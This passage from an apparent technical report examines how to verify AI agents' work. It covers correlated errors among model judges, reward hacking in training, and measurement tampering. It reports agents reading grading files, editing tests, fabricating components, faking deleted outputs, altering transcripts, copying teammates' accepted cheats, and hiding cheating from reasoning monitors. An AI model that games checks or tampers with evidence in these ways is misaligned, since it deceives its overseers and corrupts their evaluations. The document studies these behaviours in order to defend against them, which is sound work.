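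Sometimes the agent should stop and ask a person to take over. Zhu and colleagues tested a planner that checks each step against every situation consistent with the evidence and rejects the step if it would break a rule in any of them. In simulated recovery tasks, two language models reached a provably safe completion in 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice and in 9 without it. But in a separate test without language models, three simpler methods did as well as the planner, each completing 28 of 37 cases. The improvement may therefore come from giving the models sound advice rather than from elaborate planning.

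### Trying the action on a copy first

A dry run performs the action on a copy of the system, where an observer can inspect the result and then reset the copy. This can reveal, before any money moves, that an agent is about to refund the wrong order. But a dry run only predicts what will happen, so someone still has to check the live record afterwards.

The copy also has to include the processes that react to a change. *World of Workflows* (2026) describes an environment built on ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal requests. The environment has 55 active workflows and about 4,800 smaller rules. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. A workflow lowers the security clearance of anyone who now has more than three items. That triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance. A dry run on a copy containing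 only the equipment list would show two successful assignments and miss these consequences.

Even a complete copy can differ from the live system when the agent acts. Zhu and Cai note that published tests of agents tend to miss live permissions and changing interfaces. An action that works on the copy might fail on the live system because the agent lacks access there. Another employee could also change the record between the dry run and the real action, making the earlier result out of date.

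A safe copy can't contact the real bank or send real emails, so it has to imitate them, and the dry run shows only how the imitation responds. LIMBO has the same limitation, because the success rate for waiting an hour depends on how long Li chose to make the simulated requests take. A company that wants to rely on waiting would need its bank to guarantee a maximum delay, because measurements of past delays can't rule out a longer one.

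## When the observer is not independent enough

Adding a second log, test or reviewer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, if a mail gateway and an approval server both take the time from one faulty clock, both logs can show the same wrong order of events.

### How much a second observer adds

Suppose a claim is false, and two observers each have a probability q of accepting it anyway. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one observer's mistake says nothing about the other's and 1 if they always make mistakes together. The probability that both accept the false claim is

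q² + r·q(1 − q).

The first term, q², is the probability if the errors are independent. If the observers always erred together, the probability would be q, which is higher by q(1 − q). The correlation determines how much of that increase to add.

The table uses q = 5%. The last column applies these rates to the example in the first section, where an agent made 200 true claims and 9,800 false ones.

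| Correlation r | Both accept a false claim | Second accepts it, given that the first did | False claims accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | about 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% | about 71 |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 43% | about 211 |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 490 |

At r = 0.4, the false claims that both observers accept outnumber all the true ones. More careful observers don't remove the problem, because at this r adding the second observer divides the number of false acceptances by at most 2.5, however small q is. If the observers' errors were independent, it would divide that number by 20 at q = 5% and by 100 at q = 1%.

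Observers can make the same errors without communicating. Suppose one in ten false claims has a 50% chance of fooling each observer, and the rest never fool anyone. Each observer then accepts 5% of false claims. Even if two observers judge every claim separately, both will accept 2.5% of the false ones, a correlation of about 0.47 between their errors.

Independence therefore takes more than separate people or machines. The observers need to fail in different ways, which can come from using different evidence, methods or interpretations of the claim. Their errors should also differ from the agent's. The false claims that reach an observer are mostly ones the agent failed to catch, so an observer with the same blind spots will have to check many of the claims it judges worst.

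### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers have long hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running the versions together, and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly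 tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they disagreed in borderline cases because the program worked with limited precision. Other students overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so working far apart hadn't kept the students from making the same mistakes.

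The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the program was too small to allow much diversity, that the programmers were students, and that the experiment lacked a strict development process and adequate testing. Their own study of six programs, which used a stricter process, had found few identical faults.

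In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group later tested 20 programs developed with a process close to the one the critics recommended, and also found that failures weren't independent.

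These replies are convincing on whether failures were independent. The objections about scale and experience still matter for how large the effect would be elsewhere, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if several programs produce the *same* wrong answer. When observers report detailed results, such as the balance of a bank account, two different wrong answers show that there is an error. But if observers can only accept or reject a claim, two that wrongly accept it will agree, even if they made different mistakes.

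*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, attempted the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

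The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting couldn't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

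### Errors that language models share

Other studies have found the same pattern with different tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models, none of them among today's strongest. A majority vote among five solutions achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from one model, this fell to 24%. Changing the prompt, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

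Models also share errors when they judge instead of write. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6.

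All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Accurate judges can share more of their errors than weak ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. On the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

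Using judges from several companies barely helped. On the same benchmark, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones.

Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled its number of equivalent independent votes, but a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. A weak observer can add little even if its mistakes differ from everyone else's. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second benchmark, which tests safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

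Correlations can be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong.

### Models judging their own work

Another copy of the same model often reviews an agent's work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge their own output more leniently even when a program can determine the right verdict. In one test, models judged whether code would pass particular unit tests. Most were more likely to wrongly say that failing code would pass if they had written it, and several were over 50% more likely.

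GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and it rarely passed other models' failures, so even a modest error rate on its own code would produce a large ratio. In a separate instruction-following test, a majority vote among five judges reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

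A model judging its own wrong answer may approve it because the answer is familiar, or because the model doesn't know how to solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the other model's answer just as much, self-preference can't be the reason. With this comparison, only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant.

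An observation in *Hard2Verify* supports this caution. When Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical work, it was worst at spotting errors in its own answers. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, which suggests that Gemini's errors were simply hard to spot.

A judge may accept a false claim because it favours its own style or because it doesn't understand the problem, and the two causes call for different remedies. Hiding who wrote the answer might help with the first. The second requires giving the judge better evidence or having someone else do the checking.

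### When a different model helps

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 openly available models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much the share of correct answers rose when they kept only the answers a checker accepted. Checkers from a different model family helped most, and models checking their own answers helped least. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

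Checking also helped more with sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with factual questions. A sudoku checker can test the proposed grid against the rules, but someone checking an obscure fact usually has to know it already.

Evidence is mixed on how much it helps to use an observer model from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between companies among leading models. Both found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. The developer is therefore a poor guide to independence, and it is safer to measure shared errors on a sample of claims with known answers.

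Giving the observer different evidence often helps more than using a different model, since the same transcript may mislead a second model too. Separately written programs can fail together even when both have the same complete evidence. The two proof kernels both accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of bugs in each.

A second observer is also useless if nobody acts on its objections. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested agents that coordinate several others, one of which gave risky advice. When another agent contradicted the risky advice, the coordinator still followed it in 72% of cases on average. Changing the agents' model-family labels nearly tripled how often the coordinator consulted the risky agent. A fixed rule for combining verdicts would at least keep these labels from affecting whose evidence counts.

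### Checking a web domain from several places

The system that secures websites has such a rule. A browser trusts an encrypted connection to a site partly because an organisation called a certificate authority has confirmed that whoever requested the site's certificate controls its domain name. The authority typically gives the applicant a random string and then looks for it on the website or in the domain's public records. This is like a planted secret, except that the applicant must display the string rather than find it.

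An attacker can pass this check without changing the website. Internet traffic follows routes that networks announce to one another, and a false announcement can divert traffic meant for the real site to the attacker's server. If the authority's request takes the diverted route, the attacker's server returns the correct string and the authority issues the certificate to the attacker. But false announcements often affect only part of the internet, so a request from another continent may still reach the real site, where the string is missing.

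The CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets rules for certificate authorities, therefore requires them to check from several network locations. Since 15 June 2026, its *Baseline Requirements* have required at least four remote locations in addition to the authority's main one, and the minimum rises to five on 15 December. Remote locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that confirm the result must cover at least two of the five internet registry regions.

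The main location has to find the string. At most one remote location may fail to confirm it if there are five or fewer, and at most two if there are six or more. With four remote locations, an attacker therefore has to deceive the main location and at least three of the remote ones.

Allowing one failure keeps ordinary network faults from blocking honest applicants. If each remote check failed by accident 2% of the time, independently, a rule that all four must succeed would reject about 8% of honest requests. Allowing one failure would reduce this to about 0.2%, but an attacker would then have one fewer location to deceive.

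Checking from several locations doesn't help if every route to the server passes through the attacker. In 2023 the operator of jabber.ru, a messaging service, discovered that someone had intercepted its traffic directly in front of its servers in Germany. The interceptor had obtained valid certificates from Let's Encrypt, which was already checking domains from several locations. Adding locations also doesn't correct a flaw in the test itself, so running XBOW's browser check in ten countries would have confirmed the same false exploits in each one.

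### Rebuilding software and comparing every bit

Most people install software as a program compiled from readable source code. Reviewing the source doesn't show that the compiled program came from it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted a backdoor while the company's build system was compiling an update, and thousands of customers installed that update.

Independent rebuilding checks for this kind of tampering. Several parties compile the same source code on their own machines and compare the results bit for bit. If an intruder alters one machine's output, it will no longer match the others. To avoid detection, the intruder would have to make the same change on every machine.

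The comparison works only if untampered builds are identical. Compilers often record the date or the name of the folder they run in, and some builds process files in an unpredictable order. Until developers remove these differences, a mismatch is inconclusive, because either a timestamp or an intruder could have caused it.

A match is strong evidence that the program came from the stated source code and tools. It is no evidence that either is safe, because everyone who rebuilds the program uses the same ones:

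- **The source code.** In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library. Someone with a maintainer's access had hidden it in the published source archives, so people who built the library from those archives in the same way would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.
- **Outside components.** If a program includes a library that an attacker has altered, every rebuild includes it too.
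- **The compiler.** Ken Thompson described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler could insert a backdoor into a login program and also into any new version of itself. The source code of both would look clean.

David A. Wheeler developed a way to test a suspect compiler using a second, unrelated one. The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting compiler may contain different instructions from the suspect one, but it should behave as the source code specifies. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler was built faithfully from that source code and its builds are repeatable, the final program should match it bit for bit. If the suspect compiler adds a backdoor when compiling itself, the two would differ, unless the second compiler adds the same backdoor.

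One person with an unrelated compiler can reveal the backdoor that a hundred more users of the suspect compiler would have missed, because that person does not share the input that might be corrupt.

### When every sensor can be altered

These methods all assume that nobody can interfere with every observer at once. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, considers an AI that can. In its example, the AI operates a vault containing a diamond. The owner watches through a camera and trains the AI to choose actions after which the diamond appears to be in place. The AI could achieve this by keeping thieves out, but also by letting them take the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera.

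More cameras, scales and motion detectors make deception harder as long as the AI can't control them all. Suppose the diamond is missing, and each of ten sensors has a 5% chance of wrongly showing it in place. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten trillion. But if there's a 1% chance that the AI has altered all ten to show the diamond in place, the chance that they're all wrong is at least 1%, and adding an eleventh sensor that the AI can also alter wouldn't change this.

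In a security evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, agents tampered with evidence of their own work by altering small parts of some of the transcripts that recorded it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

An AI that puts up a picture of the diamond may well contain information about where the real one went, so Christiano and colleagues ask whether people could train it to report that information. The natural method is to reward correct answers in cases where people know the truth. But the AI could earn the same reward either by reporting what its own information implies about the diamond or by predicting what a person looking at the sensors would believe.

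The two ways give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly. They differ only when the sensors deceive people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer for training. Christiano and colleagues considered many training strategies and described a way each might fail. This is a worst-case argument. It shows that good performance on the known cases can't rule out the second kind of answer, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

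Christiano later proposed looking for changes in *why* the sensors show the diamond, an approach known as mechanistic anomaly detection. In cases that people trust, the AI predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If the AI reaches the same prediction through a different internal calculation, the detector raises an alarm. People don't have to anticipate the trick, but a harmless new situation could also change the calculation and cause a false alarm.

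Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested detectors in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which several measurements could all indicate success, either because the intended outcome had occurred or because something had altered the measurements. The detectors had to tell these cases apart using a language model that could predict the measurements. Some methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets, but they still made errors.

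In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained simple detectors to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best detector recovered 89% of the accuracy lost to the false answers, measured by how well it separated true statements from false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

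So a model that gives a wrong answer can still contain usable information about the right one. But the experimenters had used a simple trigger to create the false answers, and they knew the truth in every case. Neither experiment involved a capable AI that had worked out for itself how to alter the sensors. A detector that reads the AI's internal activity gives the owner another source of evidence, but nobody has measured how often it would fail when such an AI had made every sensor give a false reading.

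## Selecting and training agents on the verdicts

A checker that wrongly accepts one false claim in 200 is good enough for many audits. It becomes much less reliable if an agent can keep trying until the checker accepts, or if training rewards the agent for whatever the checker accepts.

### Trying until the checker accepts

Suppose a website has no flaw, an agent attacks it n times, and the checker wrongly accepts each attempt with probability f. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

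1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.5%, this is about 5% after 10 attempts and 39% after 100. XBOW made 100 attempts for each type of flaw on the software it tested. A checker with this error rate would have "confirmed" a given type of flaw in about two of every five programs that didn't have it.

The formula fits random errors, such as a slow server that happens to look like a successful timing attack, but not loopholes. An agent that finds a loophole can pass every time, while one that never finds it will keep failing.

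More attempts also change the share of accepted work that is correct. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 tasks. Each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct on half of them, and the agent can't do the other half. The checker accepts every correct attempt and 0.5% of wrong ones, and the agent stops once an attempt is accepted.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted work that is right |
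|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45 | 96% |
| 10 | about 4,400 | about 330 | 93% |
| 100 | about 4,900 | about 2,070 | 70% |
| 1,000 | about 4,900 | about 5,070 | 49% |

After ten attempts, the agent has solved most of the tasks it can, so later acceptances are mostly false. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this problem on programming tasks with incomplete tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). When they counted the harm from false acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

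Making many attempts can still be worthwhile if the checker is accurate enough. Models solve some problems in 1% of attempts or fewer, according to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). At 1%, the first section's formula requires f, the share of incorrect solutions the checker accepts, to be about 0.01% for 99% of accepted solutions to be correct.

### Fresh secrets, submission limits and a final test

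Repeating each accepted attempt on a fresh copy with a new secret reduces random errors. If the errors are independent, both checks wrongly accept an attempt only 0.0025% of the time, and the risk of at least one wrong acceptance over 100 attempts falls from 39% to 0.25%. The new secret also makes any string that leaked earlier useless. But a loophole the agent has found will probably work on the fresh copy too.

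Limiting submissions also helps, though some true claims are then no longer accepted. In the table, cutting the limit from 100 attempts to 10 prevents about 1,740 wrong acceptances and about 500 correct ones.

Feedback from the checker can make guessing easier. Suppose an agent has to submit 20 true-or-false answers. If the checker returns the number of correct answers, the agent can change one answer at a time and learn all 20 in about 20 submissions, without doing the task. If the checker returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent might need about a million guesses. However, an honest agent learns almost nothing from a bare "fail" about what to fix. Ulysses compromises by explaining why a submission failed without revealing the planted value.

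A final held-out test can catch work that fits only the visible tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for each feature. The held-out tests combined those features but required nothing beyond the written specification. On one task, which was to write a compiler, an agent produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the held-out ones. The program managing the search picked the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

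Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call both cases *reward hacking*, meaning earning a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure, but the database program looks more like ordinary unfinished work.

It didn't reliably help to show agents tests that combined features. Doing so narrowed the gap between visible and held-out scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Tests that guide a repair lose their value for grading, and so does a held-out test if failing it sends the agent back to try again.

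### How training reinforces a checker's mistakes

Choosing among attempts leaves the model unchanged, while reinforcement learning changes how it behaves on later tasks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. A common form of this training works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A checker compares each answer with an answer key, or runs tests on it, and gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
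3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.
4. It adjusts the model to make attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.
5. It repeats this process on many other tasks.

None of these steps distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one that the checker accepts. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail honestly and the eighth passes by editing the test file. The cheating attempt gets about +2.6 and each honest one about −0.4, so training makes cheating more likely. If four of the honest attempts had also passed, the cheating attempt would have got only +0.8, the same as each honest success. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly.

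Random errors usually do less harm than errors the model can trigger. If errors are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong attempts is s − f, in the first section's notation. Learning slows as this difference shrinks, but it still moves in the right direction as long as s is larger than f. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Another model, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

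In a different experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

The score used to train a model can rise while the model's work gets worse. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which facts had determined each decision, so the explanations could be scored exactly. One deliberately faulty checker required enough facts to settle the decision but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, and the model trained on its score learned to pad its explanations. The faulty checker's score reached 0.94, while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.87.

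Arunkumar and colleagues had tested the checkers before training, using explanations of known quality. The faulty checker preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. A checker that checked only whether the decision was right did no better than chance. The padding problem recurred in every further run with different settings, though its size varied. A developer can run this kind of test before training if someone can supply examples of known quality.

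### How often agents pass without doing the task

The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on what the test offers and forbids. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put a folder containing the solution and the grading tests into each of 89 command-line tasks. A program recorded any access to those files, so the measurement didn't depend on a judge's reading of the transcript.

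| Model | No warning | General warning against shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 16% |

A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't explicitly forbid reading them, so the first column may include agents that saw nothing wrong with using the files. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. Breaking an explicit rule is clearer evidence of cheating, though GLM-5.2 got around the rule in one run by running the forbidden scripts, reasoning that the instruction prohibited only reading them.

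Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where a faulty test contradicts the task so that only a cheating solution can pass, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming problems, they cheated on at most 2%, so no single figure can represent how often a model cheats.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models on longer tasks that had both honest solutions and shortcuts. The cheating rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, cheated 0.6% of the time. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

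Removing shortcuts, for example by blocking access to the grader's files, cut cheating by 88% without lowering the success rate. There may be many such shortcuts. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three models looked for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing them, and succeeded on 409 (22%). The models were told to cheat, so the result measures weaknesses in the tasks rather than how often agents would exploit them unprompted.

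Agents can also fake a missing part of the job. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), tests passed only because an agent had written its own replacement for a component the software needed. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but didn't prevent it.

A good checker gives fabricated work no credit. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It created placeholder files with the same names and typed in the results by hand, reasoning that the grader probably looked only at the final state, but it scored zero.

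### Whether the habit spreads

A model can learn to cheat from training examples that passed a faulty check. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a number puzzle that a model could solve honestly or pass by altering the puzzle or its test. They first trained models on 15,599 examples from a stronger model, keeping only examples that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating.

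During later reinforcement learning, two of the models learned to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts. Neither learned to cheat in reinforcement learning without the examples. A Llama model of similar size did not learn to cheat even with the examples. Khalifa and colleagues also report that the cheating carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

Learning to cheat on faulty tests can also affect a model's behavior outside programming. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model on coding tasks with faulty tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one in which it could frame a colleague to gain influence. It showed no such change in runs where it didn't learn to cheat. Because of the hints, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover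 cheating by itself.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from this method. They also tried using about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach the model beforehand that cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model said it agreed, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than it did without the documents.

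Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that agents built on small models could lead stronger ones to cheat, and that the cheating could persist when the system chose among several candidate solutions.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how a checker's verdict affects this imitation. Each programming problem had one faulty test, and the instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass it. Most experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

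Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. A system could keep rejected cheats out of the record, but Vaid leaves this for future research.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they arrived before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

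The habit carried over to a second problem in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never changed, so these experiments show the influence of shared text, not a lasting change in the model.

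### Training agents to check their work

Verdicts can also help developers select good examples for training. After finding that agents' own checks miss many errors, Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models to check and repair their work better. Each model first completed a solution to a task. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, repair any errors and check again.

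Luo and colleagues kept only runs whose final result passed the official evaluator. They deleted the extra instructions and trained each weaker model to imitate only GLM-5.2's part of each run. For comparison, they trained the same models on complete runs by GLM-5.2. The table shows success rates on TerminalBench 2.1.

| Model | Before training | Trained on complete runs | Trained on checking and repair |
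|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Training on checking and repair improved the three models by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. It probably did better than training on complete runs because the models practised on their own kinds of mistakes. Training on complete runs also lowered their scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6 to 26 points, while training on checking and repair changed them by −2.2 to +4.3 points.

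Better checking accounts for only part of the gain, because the first solutions also improved. On average, the share of first solutions that were right rose by 5.5 points, and the net improvement after the first solution rose by 7.2 points. The trained models wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text, but they took fewer turns and so reread their earlier work less often. On tasks that the original and trained models could all solve, the total cost fell slightly for some models and by as much as 22% for others.

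Keeping only runs that pass an evaluator carries the risk that *Countdown-Code* exposed. Some of the training tasks came from SETA, where the audit of command-line tasks found 238 that agents could pass without doing the work. GLM-5.2 had instructions to check and repair, so it may have used few shortcuts, but a pass alone can't show whether a particular run used one.

### Reading the transcript as well

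An agent may fix a bug by understanding the code or by copying the developers' later fix from the project's history. Either patch can pass the tests, but a copied fix is no evidence that the agent could repair a new bug. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should therefore also examine transcripts, the records of what agents read, wrote and did.

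Transcripts can also reveal a faulty checker. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models on a simulated airline's customer-service tasks. Model judges looked for wrongly graded runs, and the researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50, including database errors and required answers that conflicted with the airline's policy. Excluding those tasks raised the average rate at which agents passed the same task five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%.

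Those figures imply that agents passed the excluded tasks only about 1.6% of the time by this measure. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost always failed would have nearly doubled the average, so the result depends on whether the excluded tasks were faulty.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that this review would still be needed with better tests, because nobody can anticipate every shortcut. How the agent succeeded may not matter to a user who needs only this one result, but it matters in an evaluation, which also has to predict whether the agent will succeed elsewhere.

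The practical objection is that reviewing transcripts is expensive. A transcript can contain a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and reviewers may need several passes to refine their criteria. Kirgis and colleagues think this is still cheaper than running more evaluations, because an agent reprocesses its growing record at every step, while a judge reads it only a few times.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses several AI reviewers to reduce the human work. It starts with criteria that flag too many runs, has people inspect the results, and then narrows the criteria. The AI reviewers at first mistook some legitimate methods for cheating, so they became more reliable when they also received the intended solution.

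A transcript is weaker evidence when the agent or its harness can alter it, so it can't replace independently observing the effect. Using a reviewer's verdict as a reward also gives the agent a reason to aim for a good verdict. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions there. Developers who want to use transcripts to detect cheating therefore have a reason to keep the reviewer's verdict out of the reward.
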